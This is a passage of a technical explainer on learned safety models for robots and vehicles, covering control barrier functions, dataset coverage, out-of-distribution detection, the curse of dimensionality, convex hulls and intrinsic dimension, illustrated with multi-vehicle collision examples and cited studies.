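# State-space dimension, dataset coverage and out-of-distribution detection in learned safety models

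## What is a learned safety model, and what does it mean for data to cover its inputs?

A learned safety model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a description of a situation and estimates how dangerous it is. Engineers fit the function to recorded examples, often because deriving it from the equations of motion takes too much computation or because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a failure. Such models are used mostly in robots, cars, drones and aircraft, where a controller proposes an action many times a second and something has to check that the action will not lead to a crash. A model fitted to a few hundred recorded drives will still output an estimate for a situation unlike any of them, and engineers cannot tell from the estimate alone whether the data supports it. Unsupported estimates tend to be more common when it takes more numbers to describe a situation.

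### States, predictors and filters

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system and its surroundings at one moment. For a car on an open field, three numbers may be enough, two for position and one for heading, the direction in which the car points. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use five for a car on a small race track, adding speed and turn rate. They computed the positions from which the car could stay on the track, and this region shrank inward from the track's edges as speed rose, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A model with position as its only input would have to give the same output for a slow car and a fast car at the same spot.

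*Nominal dimension* is how many numbers the state or the model's input contains, and it depends partly on how quantities are encoded. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses the three-number car at a fixed speed. The car's heading jumps from π to −π as it turns through due west, although its direction has barely changed. The network therefore receives the sine and cosine of the heading instead, which turns three state numbers into four inputs without giving the car any new way to move.

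A basic idea in safety-critical control, according to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), is that an action may break no rule now and still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose two cars must stay at least half a metre apart and can each turn by at most one radian per second. If they are 60 centimetres apart and driving straight at each other, with the gap closing at two metres per second, they will breach the limit in about a twentieth of a second. In that time each car can turn by only about three degrees, which is too little to prevent the breach. A state therefore counts as *unsafe* here if it breaks the rule or if no series of actions can prevent a later breach, and as safe otherwise.

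Much of the data comes as *demonstrations*, which are recorded trajectories of states and actions from an expert (such as a human driver or a trusted controller) who usually stays safe. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) collected 100 demonstrations for a car whose state is three numbers. Each trajectory starts in a small square and heads for a goal on the far side of an obstacle. Each lasts at most 200 time steps, so the dataset holds at most about 20,000 states.

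A *safety predictor* is a model trained to assign a state a cost, a safe or unsafe label, or a margin to failure. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train one on recorded robot trajectories, with each time step labeled for visible failure, such as a toppled block.

A *control barrier function* (CBF) has to do more than that. It is a function $h$ that is non-negative on a set of safe states and certifies that some action keeps the system inside the set. As Wang and colleagues write the condition, for every state $x$ in the set there must be an action $u$ with

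$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. So $h$ may fall while it is large, and at zero some action must stop it from falling further. Yang and Sibai have a clean example, a point robot that can move in any direction near a round obstacle of radius 1. The distance from the obstacle's centre, minus 1, is a valid CBF because the robot can always stand still. For a car at fixed speed the same formula fails, since a car that touches the obstacle's edge while pointing straight at it has no action that keeps it out.

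A *safety filter* replaces a proposed action when the safety predictor predicts that it is unsafe. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that checks the action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. (A *policy* is any rule that picks an action from the state.) Some filters switch to the fallback, while those based on CBFs usually look for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested a CBF-based filter on two simulated aircraft that started out facing each other. The aircraft would have collided under the ordinary controller, but with the learned CBF they passed safely from every start that the researchers tried.

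### The running example: one, two and five vehicles

The state of a vehicle on a flat field can be described by 3 numbers, two for its position and one for its heading, so two vehicles need 6 numbers and five need 15. A single vehicle only has to avoid fixed obstacles. With two or more vehicles, the safety rule is that no two come within a set distance of each other. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) states the general form of this rule, in which every vehicle must always stay out of its danger zone with respect to every other vehicle. Five vehicles form ten pairs, and a swerve that prevents a collision in one pair can make one more likely in another.

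The two-vehicle case is the aircraft problem of Robey and colleagues, with a minimum distance of 0.5 and expert flights from 400 random starting states. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) studies three cars, whose combined state is described by 9 numbers. The trained model marked some states as safe that led to a collision. This error is a *false safe verdict*, a prediction of "safe" for an unsafe state.

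### Three meanings of coverage

Engineers and statisticians use "the data cover the inputs" in at least three senses, and it's easy to prove one and rely on another.

*Geometric coverage* is defined for a chosen region of states and a chosen distance. The *covered share* is the fraction of the region that lies within that distance of at least one data point, so it depends on both choices. Robey and colleagues draw a ball of fixed radius around each state that the experts visited and require their CBF to hold on the union of the balls. The covered share of that region is 100 per cent by construction, but the covered share of all arrangements of two aircraft in the same airspace is presumably far lower. The distance also needs a scale, because positions are in metres and headings in radians. In the fixed-speed car problem above, the researchers scale a ten-metre field to the range from −1 to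 1 before passing it to the network, so a distance of 0.1 between inputs is half a metre on the ground.

*Probabilistic coverage* holds when the states a model encounters in use come from the same distribution as its training data. The error on a held-out sample is then a fair estimate of the model's average error in use. That average doesn't show how well the model predicts on rare inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a model may predict badly on rare inputs even when the two distributions are identical, because a finite dataset contains very few of them.

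A dataset has *policy-relative coverage* when it contains the states the deployed policy will visit and the actions it will take there. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose engineers collect data with a slow, conservative policy and use it to model how nearby traffic behaves. If the drone then relies on that model to fly aggressively, it enters situations that the cautious flights never produced, and the model can become dangerously inaccurate. Theorists measure this mismatch by *concentrability*, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the dataset contains it.

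The 100 car demonstrations can meet one definition of coverage and fail another. Probabilistic coverage holds if ten of them are held back as a test set, because those ten come from the same expert and the same starting square as the rest. Geometric coverage fails at any modest distance if the region is the whole field with every possible heading. The recorded cars all set out from one corner towards the opposite one, so a car driving the other way will be far from nearly every data point. Policy-relative coverage depends on the controller's task. A controller that makes the same trip in the expert's manner stays among the recorded states, while one that has to drive back leaves them almost immediately.

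Data can also cover the inputs well but follow a different distribution from the states that occur in use. For example, training states scattered evenly over the field could cover a high share of it, while real traffic clusters at a single gate. This difference need not cause harm. Robey and colleagues trained their filter on flights from random starts and tested it on symmetric, head-on ones. That is strictly a change of distribution, but the filter still worked. A change of distribution is a reason to doubt a model's measured accuracy, but it does not by itself show that the model is wrong.

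### Out-of-distribution does not mean unsafe

*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) means unlike the training data by some stated measure. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a precise definition, and the three senses of coverage help explain why. In the geometric sense, a state is OOD if it lies farther than the chosen distance from every data point. In the probabilistic sense, the term strictly applies to a source of states that differs from the source of the training data, and a single state can be called OOD only by a proxy such as low estimated density. In the policy-relative sense, a state is OOD if the deployed policy reaches it and the data lack it, so an unrecorded corner of the field doesn't count if the policy never goes there.

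Any threshold for calling an input out-of-distribution (OOD) is partly a judgment call. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. They found no principled point at which to start calling the photographs OOD.

A state can be OOD, unsafe, both or neither. Suppose two vehicles in the demonstrations pass each other near the middle of the field and never come closer than 0.55, and the minimum safe distance is 0.5. In this example, a state is OOD if it is more than 0.1 from every recorded state.

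| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Not OOD** | The vehicles pass with plenty of room, much as the experts did | The vehicles are 0.45 apart, and one of them is 0.1 away from where it stood in a recorded state |
| **OOD** | The vehicles drive along opposite edges of the field, where no expert went | The vehicles are about to meet head-on at the edge of the field, where no expert went |

A detector based on distance from the data misses unsafe states that lie close to the data. Robey and colleagues prevent this by requiring the balls around expert states to have a radius small enough that none contains a state that breaks the distance rule, which works only if someone can write down that rule.

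In Yang and Sibai's point-robot experiment, some states are OOD but safe. The expert trajectories cluster around the obstacle, and the constraint learned from them marks the open ground farther out as unsafe, although it contains no obstacles. Seo and colleagues show the more dangerous case, in which a state is OOD and unsafe. They trained a model to predict what a car's camera would show next, using recordings in which the car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they ran the model forward along a path into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot outside it, so a filter that relied on this prediction would let the real car drive in.

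A third property, whether the model is wrong about a state, doesn't always match the other two. Guérin and colleagues found OOD images that the classifier got right and ordinary-looking ones that it got wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore separate three checks for a system that finds runways in landing images: whether the conditions are ones the system was designed for, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the model is likely to fail on it. Even an error may be harmless. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away is in much less danger than one that fails to detect a nearby tree.

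### Why safety data are lopsided

Good experts avoid failure, so their demonstrations contain few or no unsafe states. A predictor fitted only to safe states could output "safe" for every state and match every training label. Testing it on held-out demonstrations would not reveal this error, because they are safe too.

Someone therefore has to supply the unsafe examples. Robey and colleagues sample points from a thin layer around the region that the experts covered and label them unsafe. This takes little effort because the points need no expert actions, but some of them may lie in places that are obviously safe. The researchers call this counter-intuitive and partly work around it. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) continues this work with conditions that depend on the density of the data. According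 to Yang and Sibai, the method treats the outermost expert states as unsafe. Yang and Sibai instead assume that they know which controller the expert would have followed if safety were no concern, and they treat the expert's departures from that controller as signs of danger.

All of these are guesses about states that nobody recorded. Yang and Sibai measured the effect of their own guesses by training a second CBF with the true labels. For the car the difference was small, with collisions in 1.8 per cent of runs using the guessed labels and 0.3 per cent using the true ones. For a drone with a six-dimensional state, the rates were 17.1 and 1.5 per cent. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that saves training time, but without the shortcut the guessed labels still led to collisions in 9.3 per cent of runs. Marking safe states as unsafe also causes problems. In Yang and Sibai's tests on the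 point robot, the method of Lindemann and colleagues never hit the obstacle but reached the goal in only 9.8 per cent of runs, having marked some of the states the experts visited as unsafe.

Recording real failures helps when it is feasible to cause them. Seo and colleagues have failure labels in their data, but for one of their tasks, the block-stacking game Jenga, the recordings don't include most of the ways the tower can fall.

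## Why does a fixed dataset cover a smaller share of the space as dimension grows?

A dataset has a fixed number of points, but the number of clearly different states multiplies with each added dimension. Dividing the space into a grid and counting the cells shows how quickly the points become too few to cover it, regardless of how they are labeled.

### Counting cells

The state of one vehicle on a ten-metre field has three numbers, two for position and one for heading. Dividing each axis into 10 equal bins gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells, each one metre by one metre by 36 degrees. Every further number in the state multiplies the count by ten, so a state of $d$ numbers has $10^d$ cells. For now, a cell counts as covered if it holds at least one data point.

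Now let $N$ points fall independently and uniformly over the region. One point misses a given cell with probability $1-10^{-d}$, and all $N$ points miss it with probability $(1-10^{-d})^N$, which is close to $e^{-N/10^d}$. The expected covered share is therefore about

$$1-e^{-N/10^d}.$$

With 10,000 points, the running example gives these values:

| Vehicles | Numbers in the state | Cells | Expected covered share | Points needed for a share of 0.9 |
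|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.99995 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 million | 0.01 | 2.3 million |
| 3 | 9 | 1 billion | 0.00001 | 2.3 billion |
| 5 | 15 | $10^{15}$ | $10^{-11}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ |

Most of the drop happens over a narrow range of dimensions. The same 10,000 points cover 63 per cent of the cells when the state has four numbers and 9.5 per cent when it has five. Beyond that, cells far outnumber points, nearly every point lands in a cell of its own, and the share is close to $N/10^d$. Placing the points more carefully can't help much, because $N$ points can't occupy more than $N$ cells. Even with one point per cell, they would cover only 1 per cent of the cells for two vehicles. Independent points from an uneven distribution cover fewer cells on average than uniform ones, because more of them land in cells that already have data.

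The last column comes from solving the formula for $N$. Covering a share $s$ of the cells takes about $10^d \ln\frac{1}{1-s}$ points, so each added dimension multiplies the data required by ten for any fixed $s$. At ten independent states per second, covering 90 per cent of the cells would take less than four minutes for one vehicle, about 64 hours for two and seven million years for five.

The factor of ten is the number of bins per axis. With two bins per axis, the five-vehicle grid has only 32,768 cells, and 10,000 points cover about 26 per cent of them. But each cell is five metres wide and spans half a turn of heading, so two vehicles in the same part of the field could be touching or several metres apart. Even one-metre bins are too coarse to check a minimum distance of half a metre. Halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of cells by 8 for one vehicle, 64 for two and 32,768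 for five.

### Covering a region with balls

A grid has arbitrary edges, so two nearly identical states can fall in different cells. Balls around the data points avoid this problem. The *covering number* of a region is the smallest number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ that together contain it.

Suppose the region is itself a ball of diameter $r$. Its volume is $(r/2\epsilon)^d$ times that of one small ball, so a cover needs at least that many. To get an upper limit, pick points in the region one at a time, each more than $\epsilon$ from all the earlier ones, until no more will fit. Balls of radius $\epsilon$ around these points now cover the region, because any uncovered state would have been a legal next pick. Balls of half that radius around the same points don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of diameter $r+\epsilon$, so there can be at most $(1+r/\epsilon)^d$ of them. Together,

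$$\left(\frac{r}{2\epsilon}\right)^d \le \text{covering number} \le \left(1+\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^d.$$

Engineers usually shorten this to "of order $(r/\epsilon)^d$". Robey and colleagues give this order for the number of samples their method needs, whether the samples are drawn from a grid or at random. They checked the spacing in full for a system with two state variables, where the safe region was a ring less than one unit across and every state in it was within about 0.017 of a data point. There, $r/\epsilon$ is about 56, and $56^2$ is roughly 3,100. With six state variables, as in their aircraft problem, the same ratio would give about 31 billion.

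### Distance to the nearest data point

It is also useful to turn the question around and ask how far a typical state is from the data. The answer needs the volume of a ball. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the volume of a ball of radius 1 as

$$\kappa_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(1+d/2)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the function that extends the factorial to fractions. If each axis has length 1, then $N$ balls of radius $t$ cover at most $N\kappa_d t^d$ of the region. With 10,000 points and a radius of 0.1, that is at most about 5 per cent for two vehicles and $4 \times 10^{-12}$ for five.

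A random new state therefore lies within $t$ of the data with probability at most $N\kappa_d t^d$. Averaging over all values of $t$ gives a lower limit on the expected distance to the nearest data point:

$$\frac{d}{d+1}\,(N\kappa_d)^{-1/d}.$$

The online statistics chapter *The curse of dimensionality* plots this limit beside simulated averages. For 10,000 points, the limit is 0.022 of an axis length when each point has 3 coordinates, 0.14 with 6 and 0.54 with 15. Spread evenly over the coordinates, the gap for one vehicle would be about 12 centimetres in position and 4.5 degrees in heading. For two vehicles it would be 21 degrees in each heading and 57 centimetres in each position coordinate, which is more than the half-metre separation that the model has to judge. For five vehicles it would be 50 degrees and 1.4 metres. The limit shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$, so halving the gap for five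 vehicles would take 32,768 times as much data.

Much larger dimensions occur when a model works from camera images, because a network typically turns each image into hundreds or thousands of numbers. A cube that holds a share $q$ of uniformly spread data must have side $q^{1/d}$, as TH Köln's *An Interactive Guide to the Curse of Dimensionality* explains. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, apply this to 50,000 random points in 2,048 dimensions. A cube expected to hold 10 of them contains a share of 0.0002, so its side is

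$$0.0002^{1/2048} \approx 0.9958.$$

By construction, this cube has only one five-thousandth of the space's volume, although Ghosal and colleagues describe it as covering the entire space. It spans almost the full length of every axis, so the ten nearest points inside it may differ from the new input by almost any amount in any given coordinate and are not "near" in the ordinary sense. The calculation assumes uniform data, but a trained network's features are usually far from uniform.

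### Why demonstrations cover less than independent points

All of these figures are generous to a dataset of demonstrations. A vehicle can't jump across the field between two time steps, so each recorded state lies close to the one before it. A trajectory is a one-dimensional curve, however many numbers describe the state, and the states within $\epsilon$ of it form a thin tube. For a curve of length $L$, the volume of that tube is at most

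$$\kappa_{d-1}\,\epsilon^{d-1}L + \kappa_d\,\epsilon^d,$$

where the last term accounts for the rounded ends.

Suppose the 10,000 states for two vehicles come from 50 trajectories of 200 states each, and each trajectory is twice as long as one axis. Consecutive states are then only about 0.01 apart, so balls of radius 0.1 around them overlap almost completely and form a tube along each trajectory. The 50 tubes cover at most about 0.55 per cent of the region, whereas 10,000 independent points would cover about 5 per cent. Increasing the number of independent points to 100,000 would cover about 40 per cent, but getting 100,000 states by recording the same trajectories ten times as often would produce the same tubes.

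Tubes also overlap when the trajectories have similar starts and destinations, as in Yang and Sibai's car dataset. The data cover even less of the space if the expert always reacts to a given state in the same way, because the starting state then determines the whole trajectory. If the starting states vary in only two numbers, all the recorded states lie on a set with at most three dimensions, two from the starting state and one from time. More demonstrations with starting states from the same range only add states within that set.

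Robey and colleagues call the exponential sample requirement undesirable, but they observe that demonstrations pick out the part of the state space where the desired behaviour happens, so the region that needs covering has a much smaller diameter. For two aircraft, halving the diameter cuts the requirement by a factor of 64. However, the requirement still grows with the sixth power of the diameter, and the saving depends on the system remaining in that smaller region. They propose future work on guarantees for "typical" behaviour in place of uniform coverage.

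### New samples usually fall outside the convex hull

A new state might be far from every data point and still lie inside the dataset's *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains the data. In two dimensions, the hull's outline is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Some engineers who use a fitted model as a constraint in an optimisation problem confine the search to the hull, because they don't trust the model outside it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) warns that this may be too conservative in high dimensions, where new samples almost never lie inside the hull.

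Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above roughly 100 dimensions, a dataset of realistic size allows almost no interpolation. They define interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. In one test, they ran images through a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept a random few of its 512 output features. With a million training images, 90 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull when they kept 10 features, 26 per cent when they kept 20, and 1 per cent when they kept 30.

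*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) pointed to the geometric reason: most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a cube, the share of states within 5 per cent of an axis length of some face is 27 per cent when 3 numbers describe a state, 47 per cent with 6 and 79 per cent with 15. A new state is therefore likely to be near an extreme in at least one coordinate, and the hull often doesn't reach that far.

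Covering most of the space with the data's convex hull still takes far less data than filling a grid. In *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid (1992) proved that the hull of $N$ uniform random points in a $d$-dimensional cube fills almost none of the volume when $N$ is below about $2.136^d$ and almost all of it when $N$ is above. The result holds in the limit of large $d$, so it is only a rough guide for states with few dimensions. Each added dimension multiplies the data needed by about 2.1, compared with ten for the grid. The threshold is about 95 points for two vehicles and 88,000 for five. With 10,000 points, most new two-vehicle states are therefore probably inside the hull, even though 99 per cent of the grid cells are empty.

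The number of points needed to cover a region depends on its shape. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) shows that for a broad class of distributions on convex shapes, the number of points must grow at least exponentially with dimension before their convex hull has significant volume. For a ball, the number must grow faster than exponentially. Bonnet and colleagues show that the hull begins to fill a significant share of a $d$-dimensional ball when the number of points $N$ is of order $(d/2x)^{d/2}$, and that this share is $e^{-x}$.

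Balestriero and colleagues state a much lower threshold for the ball, $2^{d/2}/d$, which appears to be a mistake. At roughly that many points, some points of a random sample start to fall inside the hull of the others, but the hull can fill only a tiny fraction of the ball. For $d=100$, their formula gives about $10^{13}$ points, while filling half the ball takes about $10^{93}$. The error doesn't weaken their argument, since the correct number makes interpolation even rarer.

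### Does it matter whether a state is inside the hull?

A model can still be right about a point outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues note that image classifiers work well on test images that are nearly all outside the hull, and conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises. The test images may also not be far outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lies outside the training hull, but by only about 27 per cent of the hull's diameter.

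In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometric argument but disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate. The experiments used small networks that classify handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs and represent each image as 128 numbers just before the final decision. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, could reduce these to 8 or even 4 with almost no loss of accuracy. Nearly all test images were inside the convex hull of the training data in that compressed space.

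That result alone would be weak evidence, because compression can make points appear to lie between others when they don't. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but eight common methods for plotting such data in two dimensions did not preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder at least preserved the information that the classifier needed.

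In a further experiment, with each image compressed to 16 numbers, about half the test images were inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot could therefore test whether hull membership or distance to the nearest training image better predicted accuracy. Distance was the main predictor, and the effect of hull membership was unreliable across networks. Images inside the hull were more likely to be misclassified if they were far from any training image. Networks usually classified images correctly when they were just outside the hull but close to the training data. This pattern did not appear with some distance measures for one group of networks, which also performed poorly overall.

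A point can lie outside the hull of a dataset and still be close to the data. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through every axis, and the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of axes. Yet a few evenly spaced samples along such a curve are enough for every other point on it to be close to one of them. For a safety model, the covered share is therefore more useful than hull membership, since knowing that a state is outside the hull does little to help decide whether to trust a verdict.

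### The assumptions behind the count

The grid calculation assumes that the region is bounded, the resolution is fixed and every direction in the state space matters to safety. To argue that it overstates the problem for a particular system, one must show that at least one of these assumptions is too strict for that system.

The region may be too large, because it includes arrangements that the vehicles will never reach. But if every axis were half as long and the cells stayed the same size, the five-vehicle case would still have $5^{15}$ cells, or about 30 billion, which is three million for each of the 10,000 data points.

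If the correct verdict changes slowly from state to state, one data point supports predictions over a wider area, so the resolution may be too fine. This is plausible when vehicles are far apart, but much less so when they are about to touch, because a few centimetres then separate safe from unsafe.

Some directions may be irrelevant to safety. Adding each vehicle's paint colour to the five-vehicle state as one more number would multiply the number of grid cells by 100,000, but it would not make collisions harder to predict for a model that had learned to ignore colour. The data may also vary in far fewer directions than the state has numbers. The exponent is then the number of directions in which the data vary, called the intrinsic dimension.

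## When does the number of dimensions overstate the problem?

Five vehicles have a state of 15 numbers, but a safety model for them may need far less data than it would take to fill a grid of $10^{15}$ cells. A small dataset can be enough if the data lie near a low-dimensional set, or if the correct output changes smoothly, depends on few variables, splits into parts, or has a general form that engineers already know. A problem can have any one of these kinds of structure without the others.

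### Data near a low-dimensional set

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define intrinsic dimension for manifolds, which generalise smooth curves and surfaces. A manifold has intrinsic dimension $d$ if $d$ coordinates are enough to describe the neighbourhood of each of its points. The surface of a cylinder has intrinsic dimension two, although locating a point on it in space takes three numbers.

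Sometimes the intrinsic dimension follows from the task. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) studies robot arms with six and seven joints. A task constraint that fixes $k$ of an arm's $n$ degrees of freedom leaves a set of joint positions with dimension $n-k$. For example, keeping the gripper at one point in space fixes three degrees of freedom, so the joint angles of a seven-joint arm can vary in only four independent directions.

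Usually nobody knows the dimension in advance, and researchers estimate it from the distances between data points. One common method takes the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density of the data is roughly uniform nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre is then the ratio of two volumes:

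$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}.$$

On a curve, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for half of all points. On a three-dimensional set this happens for one point in eight, and on a 15-dimensional set for one in 32,768. The estimate is the dimension $d$ that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to expert demonstrations from simulated robots. The camera dataset has 80,000 examples, and the others have 20,000 each.

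| Simulated robot | Numbers in the input | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 4.4 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6.6 |
| Ant | 111 | 7.8 |
| Cheetah, seen through a camera | 63,504 | 9.0 |

These reductions are large, but they don't make the data dense. With ten bins per axis, the number of cells that a $d$-dimensional set passes through grows like $10^d$. By that rough count, 20,000 independent states would cover about 59 per cent of those cells for the hopper, 0.5 per cent for the half-cheetah and 0.03 per cent for the ant.

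The estimates are also imprecise. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a related method that can use more neighbours. For ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 pixel values each, they estimated 26 dimensions with three neighbours and 43 with twenty. Their method assumes independent samples and a locally constant density, and they don't know whether real photographs meet these conditions. They therefore tested it on pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar check on spheres of known dimension. The estimates were generally close, and were more accurate when the intrinsic dimension was small relative to the nominal one. Recorded trajectories violate the independence assumption,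 so the decimals in the table should be given little weight.

There is better evidence that the intrinsic dimension, whatever its exact value, is the dimension that determines how much data a model needs. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two dog breeds from 16, 32, 64 or 128 random inputs and trained networks to tell the breeds apart. Networks needed more training pictures to reach a given error when the generator used more inputs. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side while keeping 128 inputs made little or no difference. The pattern was similar but less regular on real photographs, and Pope and colleagues concluded that other features of the data matter too.

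### When the state leaves the set

A robot's data can be low-dimensional because of how its controller behaves, even if the robot could reach a much wider range of states. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) studies the states that policies reach after reinforcement learning. It proves that, close to a given starting state, these states concentrate around a set of dimension at most $2d_a+1$, where $d_a$ is the number of control inputs. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the state space. The proof assumes motion without randomness, a short time span and a very wide network with one hidden layer. The estimated dimensions for four simulated robots were below the bound.

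For five vehicles that can only steer, the bound is 11 directions, compared with 15 numbers in the state. If each vehicle can also change its speed, there are ten control inputs and the bound rises to 21, which exceeds 15 and so doesn't help. Varied starting states would add directions in either case.

The result from Tiwari and colleagues does not cover every state that a system can reach. In one experiment, they ran 1,000 random policies on a system with a single control input and between 3 and 10 state variables. The right sequence of controls could move this system to any state, but the states that the policies reached had an estimated dimension of at most 3. The low dimension came from the policies, so a gust of wind, a stuck wheel or a different controller could still take the system to states that the policies never reached.

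A disturbance is unlikely to stay within the directions that the data cover. If a push moves the half-cheetah's 17-number state in a random direction, only about 39 per cent of the push's squared length lies along a set of dimension 6.6, so the state moves away from the set by roughly 78 per cent of the push's length. Real pushes aren't random, but nothing makes them follow the directions in which an expert's states happen to vary. Pope and colleagues used the same effect deliberately when they added noise with many independent directions to ordinary photographs, which raised the intrinsic dimension to at least that of the noise.

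Suppose two vehicles always pass on the right in the demonstrations and steer the same way each time. Their headings are then predictable from their positions, and the data vary in fewer than six directions. If one vehicle's steering jams, its heading no longer matches its position, and the model receives a combination of heading and position that no demonstration contains. Many failures begin when the usual relation between variables breaks in this way.

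Andriopoulos and colleagues measured expert demonstrations, and Tiwari and colleagues measured trained policies, so their low estimates describe normal operation. The estimates are good evidence that a modest dataset can support predictions during normal operation, but they do not cover the states after a fault, which are among the main reasons for having a safety filter.

### A smooth target

Suppose the quantity to predict, such as a margin to failure, has $s$ bounded derivatives, and a dataset contains $n$ noisy measurements of it. Statisticians describe the difficulty by the *minimax* error, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest function of that kind. The squared error falls at the rate

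$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

For $s=1$, which means a bounded slope, the formula comes from a trade-off between two errors. A basic estimator divides the space into cells of width $h$ and predicts the average measurement in each. The true value varies by order $h$ within a cell, which adds a squared error of order $h^2$. Each cell holds about $nh^d$ points, so noise in the average adds a squared error of order $1/(nh^d)$. Smaller cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are of equal order when $h=n^{-1/(2+d)}$, which gives a total of order $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. If the function is smoother, fitting a polynomial of degree $s-1$ in each cell reduces the first error to order $h^{2s}$, and balancing the two errors again gives the general rate.

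Halving the squared error therefore takes $2^{1+d/(2s)}$ times as much data:

| Vehicles | Numbers in the state | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 362 | 27 | 2.8 |

Enough smoothness almost cancels the effect of dimension on the rate at which the error falls, but that rate only applies once there is plenty of data, and it leaves out a constant that can be enormous. With $s=15$ and 15 state variables, the polynomial in each cell has about 78 million coefficients, so a dataset of 10,000 states couldn't determine even one polynomial.

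Safety targets are also seldom that smooth. A safe-or-unsafe label jumps between two values. The distance to the nearest vehicle has a kink wherever a different vehicle becomes the nearest. The margin by which a car can miss an obstacle has a kink where the best manoeuvre changes from a left swerve to a right one. For a symmetrical obstacle, this happens when the car approaches head-on. At these kinks, $s=1$ is the realistic value. A function with a few kinks is still easier to learn than the hardest function with a bounded slope, so the factor of 362 is probably too pessimistic for it.

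The rate is an average over states from the same source as the data. Away from the data, smoothness helps only if there is a known limit on how fast the target can change. For the distance between two vehicles, that limit is easy to find. If the vehicles are 3 metres apart in a recorded state, they also meet the half-metre minimum in every state where each has moved by at most 1.25 metres. If they are 60 centimetres apart, this is guaranteed only for moves of up to 5 centimetres. Smoothness therefore saves the most data in states where the vehicles are far from danger.

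### A target that splits into parts

The correct output may not depend on every number in the state, as with paint colour. It may also be a simple combination of parts, each of which depends on only a few numbers. Whether any of five vehicles are too close right now is an example. If $p_i$ is the position of vehicle $i$, the margin is

$$m(x)=\min_{i<j}\ \lVert p_i-p_j\rVert-0.5,$$

a minimum over ten pairs. A model only has to learn one function for a pair and apply it ten times.

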